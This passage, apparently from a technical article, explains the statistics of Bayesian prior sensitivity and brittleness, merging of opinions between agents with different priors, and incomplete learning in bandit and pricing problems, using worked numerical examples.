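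Few people would believe in a spike at exactly that point, so Berger and Berliner also considered symmetric contaminations with a single peak. If these contaminations must peak at 0 in this example, the interval's probability stays at about 0.95 or above for all three sample sizes, because such a distribution cannot have a spike at the interval's edge. Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the ranges of the posterior mean, the posterior variance and the probability of a set for single-peaked contaminations, with and without symmetry.

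### Local sensitivity as the sample grows

Computing a range can be impractical in a model with many parameters, so statisticians often calculate a local sensitivity instead. This is the change in the posterior per unit of change in the prior, in the limit of small changes. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, found that local sensitivity usually grows with the sample. When changes are measured in total variation (TV) and any contamination is allowed, it equals the highest likelihood divided by the average likelihood under the prior. With k unknown parameters and a sample of size n, this ratio grows in proportion to n^(k/2).

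The rate comes from the posterior's width, which shrinks as 1/√n in each of k directions. The prior probability of the region the data support therefore shrinks as n^(−k/2), and a contamination concentrated there predicts the data about n^(k/2) times as well as the original prior does. In the normal example above, the sensitivity is √(n + 1), which is 10 after 99 observations and 100 after 9,999.

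Gustafson and Wasserman tried several restrictions on the contamination. Some made the sensitivity fall as the sample grew, while others did not change the rate.

| Distributions toward which the prior moves | Measure of change | Sensitivity as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | TV | Grows as n^(k/2) |
| Densities within a small ratio of the prior's | TV or a family of divergences that includes KL | Grows as n^(k/2) |
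| All normal distributions | TV | Grows as n^(k/2) |
| Normal distributions with the same variance as a normal prior, one parameter | TV | Falls as 1/√n |
| All normal distributions, from a normal prior, one parameter | The same family of divergences | Falls as 1/n |

The rows with TV use ordinary contamination. The last row uses a geometric version, which multiplies the prior density by a small power of the ratio between the two densities. Both falling rates are for normally distributed data.

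The second row is compatible with the guarantee for priors with a bounded ratio. The row shows sensitivity, which is the TV distance after the data divided by the distance before, while the guarantee limits only the distance after. Suppose an agent raises the prior density by 10% on a region with a prior probability of 0.001, and that region ends up with half of the posterior. The change is about 0.0001 in TV before the data and 0.024 after, so the sensitivity is about 240. More data can raise the sensitivity by concentrating the posterior on a smaller region, where the same 10% increase changes the prior less, but the posteriors still can't move more than 0.024 apart.

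Even where sensitivity falls as n grows, a conflict between the prior and the data raises it. In Gustafson and Wasserman's calculations for the last row, which use a prior centered on 0 with variance 1, the sensitivity after 100 observations is 0.010 if the sample average is 0 and 0.313 if it is 4. Gustafson (1996), in *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations*, found that sensitivity also depends heavily on how one measures changes to the prior, and that with more parameters, the class of changes must be narrower for sensitivity to behave sensibly in large samples. Martyn Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, proposed local diagnostics that are simple to calculate from the posterior samples that statisticians already draw, along with a check for prior-data conflict.

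Sprungk gives a reason why the growth isn't just a quirk of local measures. If a prior spreads its probability over a continuum, removing a small region around the truth changes the prior very little in TV. For example, one agent might have a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, and another might have the same prior with the values from 0.595 to 0.605 removed. If 60% of the flips are heads, their posteriors separate as follows.

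| Number of flips | TV between the posteriors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 |

Theorems about long-run agreement don't apply here, because one prior has no weight near the truth. Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. After 100,000 flips, the two agents' predictions for the next flip differ by no more than about 0.005, so they would accept almost the same bets on it, but they would disagree almost completely about a bet on whether the chance of heads is between 0.595 and 0.605.

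### The brittleness theorems

Owhadi and colleagues proved much stronger negative results about agents that learn an unknown distribution from measurements with finite precision. Each hypothesis is a distribution of the data, and the agent is estimating some quantity that depends on that distribution, such as its mean. The agent observes only that each data point lies within a distance δ of some value.

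Their first theorem assumes that the largest probability any hypothesis gives to an interval of radius δ goes to zero as δ shrinks. This holds for most continuous models but not for models with a finite list of outcomes. The perturbation replaces each hypothesis with another distribution at most α away, in total variation or the Prokhorov metric. For every α above zero, if the measurements are precise enough, the posterior values these perturbations can produce cover at least the whole range the original prior allowed. The precision required doesn't depend on the number of data points.

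In one example, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 has a parameter θ with a uniform prior, and increasing θ moves the mean from near 0 to near 1. After a single observation at 0.5, the posterior expectation of the mean under the original model is 0.5. The perturbed model divides the density by about a billion in a narrow gap around 0.5, but only for values of θ below 0.999. Because the gap is narrow, each new distribution stays close to the old one in total variation distance. If the measurement is precise enough to place the observation inside the gap, the observation is far more probable when θ is at least 0.999. Those values of θ had only 0.1% of the prior probability, but they receive almost all of the posterior probability, and the expected mean jumps to nearly 1. Putting the gap in every distribution except those with θ near 0 would instead move the expected mean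 to nearly 0.

This is a more extreme version of the 0.91 example, but the change is small in a different sense. Each hypothesis moves only slightly, yet 99.9% of the prior now rests on distributions that the original prior didn't include, so the TV between the two priors over distributions is 0.999. The perturbation also isn't small in Sprungk's bound for a change in the likelihood, which uses the average change in the log likelihood of the observed data. That average is about 20.7 for a factor of a billion.

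The second theorem concerns agents that specify only some features of their prior. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, consider an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and fix only the prior for its first k moments (the averages of X, X² and so on up to X^k). The possible posterior expectations of the mean approach the full range from 0 to 1 as the measurements become more precise, for any k and any number of data points, even though the mean is one of the moments whose prior is fixed.

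The required precision can be extremely fine, however. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* gives a bound for a single observation and a uniform prior on the moments. With k = 1, the bound guarantees that some prior in the class gives a posterior expectation above 0.9 once δ is below about one millionth. With k = 10, it guarantees this only once δ is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Brittleness might begin at coarser precision than the bound requires, but Owhadi and colleagues take the bound to suggest that, at a fixed δ, fixing enough moments removes the brittleness.

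They also argue that learning and robustness conflict. In another example, the agent wants to know the probability that a measurement is at least 0.75, and assumes only that the measurement's expected mean is 0.375. Before any data, the highest probability consistent with this assumption is 0.5. Suppose every hypothesis must give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. The likelihoods of two hypotheses can then differ by a factor of up to α², and the highest posterior probability is 1 / (1 + 1/α²). If α is 1, the highest probability stays at 0.5, but the agent learns nothing because every hypothesis predicted the data equally well. If α is 2, it rises to 0.8, and if α is 10, to 0.99. When the tolerance applies to each observation separately, the factors multiply. A tolerance of 10% per observation allows a posterior probability of 0.87 after ten observations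 and 0.9999 after fifty.

### How much brittleness matters

One reply is that the worst priors depend on the data. In the example, the gap is exactly where the observation fell, and an agent that chose its model beforehand could put it there only by accident. The proof of the average bound makes this precise. If each hypothesis's distribution for one independent observation changes by at most α in total variation (TV), the joint distribution of the hypothesis and n observations changes by at most nα, so the expected TV between the posteriors is at most 2nα. For α of one millionth and 1,000 observations, this limit is 0.002.

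Owhadi and colleagues answer that worst priors always depend on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole approach. In an update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) also say that brittleness seems inherent to any analysis that computes worst priors for the observed data. This is a good answer for a statistician who wants to know which conclusions a partial description of the prior permits, but the average bound is more relevant to an agent that wants to know how often a small, accidental error will mislead it.

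But the average bound assumes that the data come from one of the agent's own models. Owhadi and colleagues give a case where they don't. The true distribution is some distance from every hypothesis in the first agent's prior. A second agent has the same prior, except that a tiny fraction ε of it is moved to distributions around the truth. The second agent's posterior converges to the truth, while the first agent's can never get closer to it than its nearest hypothesis. This difference arises without tailoring the second prior to a particular data set.

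Another reply is to choose a stricter measure of closeness. Requiring the ratio between the priors to be bounded excludes the second agent's change, because that change gives weight to distributions that the first agent ruled out. If the likelihoods also change, their ratios must be bounded too. Owhadi and colleagues accept that measuring perturbations in KL divergence restores a form of robustness concerning the distribution of posteriors over random data. But the agent must then control its approximation errors in KL or an even stricter measure. If an algorithm makes the approximate posterior accurate only in TV, conclusions could still be unstable when that posterior becomes the prior for the next update.

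In *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors*, Sullivan (2017) proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior varies smoothly with the observed data, and notes that similar results hold for errors in the likelihood. He describes stability with respect to the prior as more delicate, especially when no hypothesis is exactly true, and says that brittleness arises in the limit of infinitely fine data.

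The agent can also use the data less exactly. Miller and Dunson (2015) proposed a "coarsened" posterior, which conditions on the observed data being close to data from the model instead of identical to them. In a common approximation, the agent raises the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 1/2 in the 0.91 example, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 32, and the posterior probability of H falls to 0.24. If H is true, the agent also takes longer to learn this. In 2017, Sullivan called it an open question whether coarsening gives robust conclusions in general. Owhadi and colleagues argue that even if the data are rounded to a fixed precision, worst-case brittleness can persist as the number of observations grows.

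## When agents with different priors come to agree

So far, the agents have updated on a fixed amount of data. Suppose instead that two agents watch the same stream of observations forever. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that, under one condition, their predictions converge, however different their priors were. Bayesians often cite such results to answer the complaint that priors are subjective.

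### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be the probabilities that two agents give to events in an infinite sequence of observations. Each agent gets these by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by its prior. Suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, as both agents update on the same observations, the TV distance between their forecasts of the entire future goes to zero with probability 1 under Q. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* notes that if P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, this happens with probability 1 under both.

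Agents who share a countable list of hypotheses, and give each one positive weight, meet the condition. An agent that gives a hypothesis a weight of 0.01 gives every event at least 0.01 times its probability under that hypothesis. If the agent gives an event probability zero, so does every hypothesis on the list. The agents therefore agree about which events have probability zero, even if one gives a hypothesis a weight of 0.9 and another gives it one in a billion.

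The proof follows the ratio R_n between the probabilities that Q and P gave to the first n observations. Under P, the expected value of the next ratio equals the current one, as with a gambler's capital in a fair game. A nonnegative quantity with this property settles down to a limit R with probability 1, and absolute continuity ensures that R is positive and finite under Q. Now suppose that Q still gives some future event a probability of 0.6 while P gives it 0.5. Under P, the ratio will then end up, on average, at 1.2 times its current value if the event happens and at 0.8 times if it doesn't. A ratio that has almost settled has no room for such moves, so the disagreement must shrink. In symbols, the TV between the forecasts is

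½ × E_P[ |R / R_n − 1| ]

where the expectation is conditional on the first n observations.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging. If P gives every finite history a positive probability and its forecasts merge with Q's, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.

They also point out that the theorem needs countable additivity, which means that the probability that any one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational choice don't require this. Suppose an agent's prior is an equal mixture of two opinions that give the same probability to every finite history but different probabilities to some event about the whole infinite sequence. No finite amount of data favors either opinion, so the agent never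 moves toward either one. Agents can therefore satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever.

### The next step and the whole future

Kalai and Lehrer (1994) distinguished strong merging from weak merging. Strong merging, which Blackwell and Dubins proved, is agreement about every event in the infinite future. Weak merging is agreement about the next observation, or about any fixed number of observations.

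Suppose one agent knows that a coin is fair, and another has a uniform prior over its chance of heads. After h heads in n flips, the second agent's probability that the next flip lands heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 0.5, so the two merge weakly. But the first agent is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.5, while the second gives that event probability zero. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the infinite future therefore stays at 1, however many flips they see.

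Weak merging is enough for most decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, only about the first 459 steps matter much. If two agents' forecasts for those steps under some policy are within 0.01 in TV, their values for that policy differ by at most about 0.02. This applies only to the policy the agents actually follow, since they may learn nothing about actions they never try.

### Whose probabilities the guarantee uses

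Vovk (2024) points out in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* that the theorem, on its Bayesian interpretation, concerns only what one of the agents believes will happen. That agent can assign probability 1 to agreement and still be wrong. The theorem becomes a guarantee about what will actually happen if Q is the process that generates the data and the agent with probabilities P has not ruled out anything that Q allows.

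Agents with different priors can also come to agree on something false. In an example from Liang, a signal comes up "a" two-thirds of the time, but the agent considers only the hypotheses that it does so 4/5 or half of the time. Berk proved in 1966 that when the truth is excluded like this, beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from it. The divergence is 0.049 for 4/5 and 0.057 for one half. After 1,000 signals in the true proportions, the evidence favors 4/5 by about 2,700 to 1. Two agents who start with different weights on these hypotheses will both become certain of 4/5, even though it is false.

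The theorem can fail to apply even when the agents barely differ. Vovk imagines two forecasters who agree except about two events. The first gives one event a probability of one in a million and the other a probability of zero, and the second does the reverse. Neither forecaster's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, so the theorem does not apply.

Vovk's alternative replaces probabilities with a betting test. A skeptic with play money bets against both forecasters at the odds they offer. Vovk proves that the skeptic has a strategy for which, on every possible sequence of observations, either the two forecasts of the infinite future converge in total variation or the skeptic's capital grows without limit against at least one forecaster.

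For next-step forecasts, there is also a bound at every finite time. If the skeptic starts with a capital of 1 against each forecaster, the capitals K₁ and K₂ can satisfy

ln K₁ + ln K₂ ≥ Σ TV²

where the sum is over the steps so far. If the forecasts differ by 0.1 in TV for 1,000 steps, the right side is 10, so the skeptic has multiplied the initial capital by at least 148 against one of the forecasters. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, gives an exact version, in which the sum of the logarithms equals an accumulated measure of the distance between the forecasts. For forecasts of the infinite future, Vovk knew of no such finite-time result in 2024.

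### A finite budget of disagreement

Agents who share a list of hypotheses have a similar bound in terms of their priors. Suppose the second agent gives every hypothesis at least c times the weight that the first agent gives it. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that the agents give to the data. For every sequence x of n observations,

P₂(x) ≥ c × P₁(x), so ln[P₁(x) / P₂(x)] ≤ ln(1/c)

The average of this logarithm under P₁ is the KL divergence from P₁ to P₂, which is therefore at most ln(1/c) as well. By the chain rule for KL divergence, this total is the sum of the expected divergences between the agents' next-step predictions. Writing KL_t for the divergence at step t,

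E₁[KL_1] + E₁[KL_2] + … + E₁[KL_n] ≤ ln(1/c)

The right side does not depend on n, so the agents have a finite budget of disagreement for all time.

If c is 1/1000, the budget is about 6.9, so the expected number of steps with a divergence above 0.1 is at most about 69. A divergence of 0.1 is roughly the difference between giving heads a 50% chance and a 29% chance.

The bound of 6.9 on the total expected divergence also limits how often the agents act differently. Suppose each step is a separate decision about the next observation, with utilities between 0 and 1, and the first agent's margin is always at least 0.2. By the earlier margin result, the second agent's best action can differ only if the total variation distance between their predictions is at least 0.1. By Pinsker's inequality, that requires a divergence of at least 0.02. The expected number of steps with that much divergence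 is at most 6.9 / 0.02, or about 345.

These expectations use the first agent's probabilities. If the first agent knows which hypothesis is true, they are averages over the real process, and c is the second agent's prior weight on that hypothesis. If that weight is 1/1000, the total expected divergence between the two agents' predictions is at most 6.9.

The KL divergence between the priors gives a tighter limit. As with TV, the agents' joint distributions over hypotheses and data are exactly as far apart as their priors, and their predictions of the data alone can't be further apart than that. If the agents give one of two hypotheses priors of 0.01 and 0.0001, the expected total divergence between their predictions is at most 0.036 nats. But this is an average under the first agent's prior, which gives a 99% chance that the unlikely hypothesis is false. If it is true, the limit on total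 divergence from the predictions of someone who knows it is true is 4.6 nats for the first agent and 9.2 for the second.

The budget doesn't determine when the disagreements occur. Suppose that under hypothesis A a warning light never comes on, while under hypothesis B it stays off for a million steps and then comes on half the time. One agent gives B a weight of 0.5 and another 0.001. For a million steps they make identical predictions and learn nothing about which hypothesis is true. At the next step, the first agent gives the light a 25% chance of coming on and the second gives it 0.05%. If they face an important decision at that step, they may act differently despite having agreed on every earlier prediction.

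### When priors rule out too much

When an agent gives the truth zero weight, its budget relative to someone who knows the truth is infinite, and its predictions may never become accurate. For a coin or an ordinary die, the predictions still become accurate if the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the true chances. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that this condition is not enough when an observation can have infinitely many values. In 1963, Freedman constructed a prior over distributions on the positive integers that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth, yet its posterior concentrates on a different distribution.

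This can happen because distributions that look close may have very different tails. Suppose the true distribution gives each positive integer k a probability of 2^(−k), so the integers above 20 together have a probability of about one in a million. A hypothesis could match the truth almost exactly up to 20 but make every larger integer less probable by a factor of e^(10,000,000). Its total variation distance from the truth is about one in a million, but the KL divergence from the truth to the hypothesis is about 9.5. A second hypothesis that is clearly wrong about the common integers can have a smaller divergence, and the posterior will then eventually give it more weight than the first. If the hypotheses closer to the truth have ever thinner tails, the posterior may never settle near the truth.

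Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply, "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." Diaconis and Freedman therefore studied a kind of prior that a practicing statistician had proposed. The statistician wants to estimate a quantity from measurements whose random errors have a symmetric but otherwise unknown distribution. He puts a normal prior on the quantity and a standard flexible prior, built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, on the error distribution. For some error distributions, the estimate does not converge to the true value. When the true value is 0, the estimate from a large sample is near some number γ about half the time and near −γ the other half. The ordinary mean or median of the measurements would converge to 0.

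The estimate fails because it behaves almost as if the errors had a Cauchy distribution. Suppose each error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. A Cauchy distribution centered at 0 then fits the measurements worse than one centered at 1.73 or −1.73, and chance variation in the sample determines which of those two fits better. Diaconis and Freedman smoothed this two-point distribution into one with three peaks, the highest at 0, and the estimate still failed.

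Diaconis and Freedman conclude that in problems with many parameters "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." They also think that small changes in the details of a prior could make Bayesian estimates in these problems work much better.

Diaconis and Freedman prove that, under some continuity conditions, a prior leads to the truth at every parameter value exactly when every other Bayesian is sure that their predictions will merge, in the sense of weak convergence, with those of an agent who holds that prior. Predictions can merge in this sense without absolute continuity, as with the fair coin and the uniform prior.

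In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico prove that if two priors over infinite sequences of zeros and ones are drawn at random, under a broad definition of "at random", the probability of even weak merging is zero. Almost surely, each agent assigns probability one to a set of sequences to which the other assigns probability zero. Real agents don't get their priors this way, and those who share a list of hypotheses satisfy absolute continuity automatically. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat absolute continuity as a harmless technical assumption.

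### Agreeing on the signals but not on the state

Even when absolute continuity holds, the theorem covers only the agents' predictions about what they will observe. Many decisions depend on something that observations reveal indirectly, such as whether a policy works. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that two agents can come to agree on all future signal frequencies yet still disagree widely about the state that determines their payoffs.

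Suppose the state is A or B, and each signal is "a" or "b". A signal's accuracy is the probability that it matches the state. If the accuracy is 0.75 and both agents know this, "a" comes up 75% of the time in state A and 25% in state B, so both agents eventually learn the state. Each agent also expects evidence to move the other's beliefs closer to its own. If agent 1 gives A a probability of 1/3 and agent 2 gives it 2/3, agent 1 expects a single signal to lower agent 2's probability from 0.667 to 0.590 on average.

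However, if "a" keeps coming up 60% of the time, both agents, being certain about the accuracy, become certain that the state is A and predict that "a" will come up 75% of the time from then on, no matter how long the 60% pattern lasts.

Now suppose that both agents are slightly unsure of the accuracy. Agent 1 is about 99% sure that it is within 0.005 of 0.74, and agent 2 is about 99% sure that it is within 0.005 of 0.76. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly from 0 to 1. After a very long run of signals, they know the share ρ that were "a". In state A, the accuracy must then be ρ, and in state B it must be 1 − ρ. If g is an agent's prior density for the accuracy,

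posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × g(ρ) / g(1 − ρ)

For agent 1, g is about 99 near 0.74 and 0.01 elsewhere. The ratio is therefore about 9,900 if ρ is near 0.74, about 1/9,900 if ρ is near 0.26, and 1 otherwise. The same holds for agent 2, with 0.76 in place of 0.74 and 0.24 in place of 0.26.

| Long-run share of "a" | Agent 1's probability of A | Agent 2's probability of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
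| 0.74 | 0.9998 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.76 | 0.333 | 0.9999 | 0.667 |
| 0.26 | 0.0001 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.24 | 0.333 | 0.0002 | 0.333 |
| Anything not near these | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The agents' final beliefs differ by about 1/3 or more, whatever the signals are. Each agent is nearly certain that it will learn the state and that the other will find the signals uninformative and return to its prior. Each expects a final gap of 5/9 on average.

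This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. Both densities are positive everywhere, so the agents' priors are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and their forecasts of the signals merge. If 74% of the signals are "a", both agents give the next one a 74% chance of being "a". But state A with an accuracy of 0.74 and state B with an accuracy of 0.26 produce signals with the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

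Making the agents less uncertain doesn't remove the gap. Suppose the width of the windows and the 1% both shrink to zero while the centers move toward 0.75, and the windows stay narrow enough not to overlap. Each agent then approaches certainty that the accuracy is 0.75 and becomes surer that it will learn the state, but the gap stays at 1/3 or more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a vanishing amount of uncertainty can cause lasting disagreement near every model in which the agents know the signal frequencies.

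The agents' beliefs about the accuracy become close only under weak convergence. In the example, the total variation distance between them is 0.99 because the windows don't overlap, and it approaches 1 as the uncertainty vanishes. If the agents had the same density for the accuracy, the ratio bound from the previous section would keep their probabilities for A within 1/3 of each other for all data, and they would nearly agree at the frequencies they both expected.

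Here an agent becomes less confident of A when the share of "a" signals rises above 0.745, and one might object that more "a" signals should never have this effect. Acemoglu and colleagues reply with the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in that journal strengthen a candidate's case for promotion, and five strengthen it more, but 2,000 would make the president doubt the description of the journal. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that disagreement can last even when confidence in A rises steadily with the share of "a" signals. In that version, each agent still expects a large gap in beliefs with a probability that doesn't vanish, but is no longer nearly certain of one.

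### Thin and heavy tails

Windows with sharp edges are a special choice, and Acemoglu and colleagues also consider agents who believe that the accuracy equals their expected value plus random noise, which is then scaled down toward zero. Suppose agent 1 expects an accuracy of 0.6, agent 2 expects 0.8, and the long-run share of "a" is 0.8. Agent 2 becomes sure that the state is A. Agent 1 expected a share of 0.6 if the state is A and 0.4 if it is B, so the observed share implies an error of 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Its conclusion depends on how much less likely the larger error is.

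If the noise is normally distributed, the density falls so fast in the tail that the difference becomes decisive as the noise shrinks. Starting from even odds, agent 1 gives B a probability of about 0.0025 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and less than one in ten billion when it is 0.05. The two agents therefore agree in the limit, as they do with other exponential tails.

If the density instead falls as a power of the error, scaling down the noise doesn't change how likely one error is relative to another. With a density proportional to 1/error², an error of 0.4 is a quarter as likely as an error of 0.2. Agent 1 therefore still gives B a probability of 0.2 as the noise shrinks, and the disagreement lasts. Such polynomial tails arise when an agent is unsure how reliable its model is. For example, a normal distribution with an unknown variance can lead to a t-distribution, which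 has polynomial tails.

With these smoother beliefs, the agents disagree greatly only if they expect clearly different frequencies. If agent 1 expected 0.79 instead of 0.6, its two possible errors would be 0.01 and 0.59, and it would give B a probability of only about 0.0003. The 1/3 gap between agents who expect almost the same frequency requires beliefs that change sharply over tiny distances.

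### Close for a long time, then apart

Lasting disagreement can also take a long time to appear. In the example with windows around 0.74 and 0.76, suppose exactly 74% of the signals are "a" at each of the sample sizes below.

| Number of signals | Agent 1's probability of A | Agent 2's probability of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 5,000 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
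| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 0.9998 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With a few thousand signals or fewer, agent 2 can attribute a share of 74% to chance variation around an accuracy of 0.76, so it is confident of A. By 20,000 signals, that explanation is less plausible than the 1% possibility that the accuracy could be anything, and agent 2 returns to its prior. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this middle period of agreement can be as long as we like, provided the agents' uncertainty about the signals is small enough. It ends sooner if the frequencies the agents expect are further apart. In one of their calculations, with the window width and the probability outside it both around 0.001, the expected gap starts growing quickly after about 30 signals.

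An agent that foresees the disagreement may change what it does today. In another of their examples, an asset pays 1 in state A and nothing in state B. Its owner gives A a probability of 1/3, and a buyer gives it 2/3. The buyer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer now or wait until both have seen an unlimited number of signals. If both know the signals' accuracy exactly, they will agree after seeing them, so the buyer gains nothing by waiting and offers 1/3 immediately, for an expected gain of 1/3.

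With a little uncertainty about the accuracy, the buyer expects to learn the state while the owner's belief returns to 1/3. If the state is A, the buyer can pay 1/3 for an asset worth almost 1. The expected gain from waiting is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the buyer waits. But if the second chance to trade came after 1,000 signals and the two held the beliefs in the table, they would nearly agree, and the buyer would do better to buy at once.

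## What an agent never learns about the actions it avoids

Merging theorems assume that both agents see the same data, but an agent's actions partly determine what data it sees. If two agents with slightly different priors take different first actions, they may see different data from then on. Each learns the consequences of the actions it takes but doesn't test its prior about the ones it avoids.

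In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs it may not know. Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.5, and an unknown arm either always pays 1, with probability p, or always pays 0. Trying the unknown arm once reveals which, and the agent can return to the safe arm at any time. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

If the unknown arm is good, trying it has a value of 1. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing on the first step, which carries 10% of the total weight, and 0.5 on every later step, for a value of 0.45. The expected value of trying is therefore

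p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.45 = 0.45 + 0.55p

The safe arm has a value of 0.5, so trying is better when p is above 1/11, or about 0.091.

| Prior probability that the unknown arm is good | Expected value of trying | First action | Value if the arm is good | Value if the arm is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 0.4995 | Safe arm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.092 | 0.5006 | Unknown arm | 1 | 0.45 |

The priors are 0.002 apart in total variation. Under the second agent's prior, the expected loss from refusing to try the unknown arm is only 0.0006, well within the loss bound. But if that arm is good, the first agent earns 0.5 forever while the second earns 1. Nothing the first agent sees can change its belief about the unknown arm, because the safe arm yields 0.5 whether the unknown arm is good or bad. If both agents saw a single trial of the unknown arm, they would agree completely.

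A more patient agent will experiment at a lower prior probability that the untried action is better. The general threshold is (1 − γ) / (2 − γ), which is 0.5 for an agent that cares only about the next step and about 0.0099 when γ is 0.99. The threshold is above zero for every γ below 1, so there are always nearby priors on opposite sides of it.

### On-policy convergence

A Bayesian agent does eventually learn how well its own policy performs. Let μ be the true environment, ξ the agent's mixture and π the policy it follows. If the prior gives μ positive weight, then

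V(π, ξ) − V(π, μ) → 0

with probability 1, where both values count rewards from the current step onward, given the history so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves this and credits Hutter with a weaker version from 2005, in which the difference shrinks on average over histories.

The proof combines two results from earlier sections. Because μ has positive weight, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the agent's forecasts of what will happen under π merge with the truth. The total variation bound on value then implies that the difference between the two values goes to zero.

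The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. The agent at 0.090 predicts a value of 0.5 and gets 0.5 from the first step, so it fully satisfies the theorem even though another policy would give it a value of 1.

An agent that overestimates a policy may follow it and find that the rewards are lower than expected, but if it underestimates a policy, it avoids that policy and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. The errors that remain after a long period of learning therefore tend to be underestimates of untried actions.

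### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists reached similar conclusions by studying a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) let the seller choose from a finite set of prices, each acting as a bandit arm. He showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn demand completely.

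In the first example, the prior alone determines whether the agent ever learns. When payoffs are random, early luck also matters, as in an example from *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2024). A safe action always pays 2, while a risky action pays either 3 or 0. The agent considers two models of the risky action. In the poor model it pays 3 with probability 1/2, and in the good model it pays 3 with probability 5/6.

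An agent that cares only about the current step takes the risky action as long as its weight on the poor model is below 0.5, so an agent that starts at 0.51 never tries it. An agent that starts at 0.49 does, but if its first payoff is 0, the weight rises to 0.74 and the agent takes the safe action from then on. Even when the good model is true, about half of the agents that start at 0.49 eventually stop taking the risky action after bad luck, compared with at most about 1% of those that start at 0.01. Battigalli and Lanzani show that a more patient agent has a higher threshold, so it takes a longer run of bad luck to stop it.

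A finite list of prices is not essential. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, studied a seller who can choose from a continuum of prices and found that learning can still remain incomplete. The reason is that some price may be uninformative. Suppose the chance of a sale is either

A: 0.8 − 0.6 × price, or B: 1.2 − 1.4 × price

with B's chance limited to the range from 0 to 1. The best price is 0.67 under A and 0.43 under B. At a price of 0.5, both hypotheses predict a sale half the time, so sales at that price reveal nothing. It is also the price that maximizes expected revenue when A and B are equally likely.

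If a seller cares only about revenue from the current customer, its price approaches 0.5 as its weight on A approaches 0.5. It also learns less from each sale, so the weight never crosses 0.5. If A is true and the seller starts with a weight of 0.49, it ends up charging 0.5 and earning 0.25 per customer instead of the 0.267 it could earn. If it starts at 0.51, the weight ends at either 0.5 or 1. A Bayesian agent's expected future weight always equals its current weight, so the seller assigns a probability of 0.02 to reaching 1. If A is true, the probability is 0.02 / 0.51, or about 4%. With a starting weight of 0.75, that probability rises to 67%.

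A seller who cares about later customers has a reason to experiment. However, if the seller moves a small distance from 0.5, the revenue lost and the value of the information gained are both proportional to the square of that distance. A sufficiently impatient seller therefore stays at 0.5.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much broader class of problems with discounting. They proved that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to certainty about the truth. Complete learning is optimal in only some of their cases. The agent may therefore stop learning without reasoning incorrectly, because, given its prior, it expects to lose more reward by gathering information than it would gain by using it.

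How much an agent learns about an action it avoids also depends on what it can infer from nearby actions. In *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991) found that whether the agent eventually reaches the true maximum depends crucially on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. For example, an agent that knows its payoff is a quadratic function of its action can locate the peak from the exact payoffs of any three different actions. If the function could have an arbitrarily narrow spike, no finite number of observations elsewhere would rule one out.

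### Self-confirming beliefs

Such learning stops at what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. In Battigalli and Lanzani's definition for a single agent, the action is best for the current step given the agent's beliefs. Every model the agent still believes possible correctly predicts what that action will produce, but the models can differ in all their other predictions.

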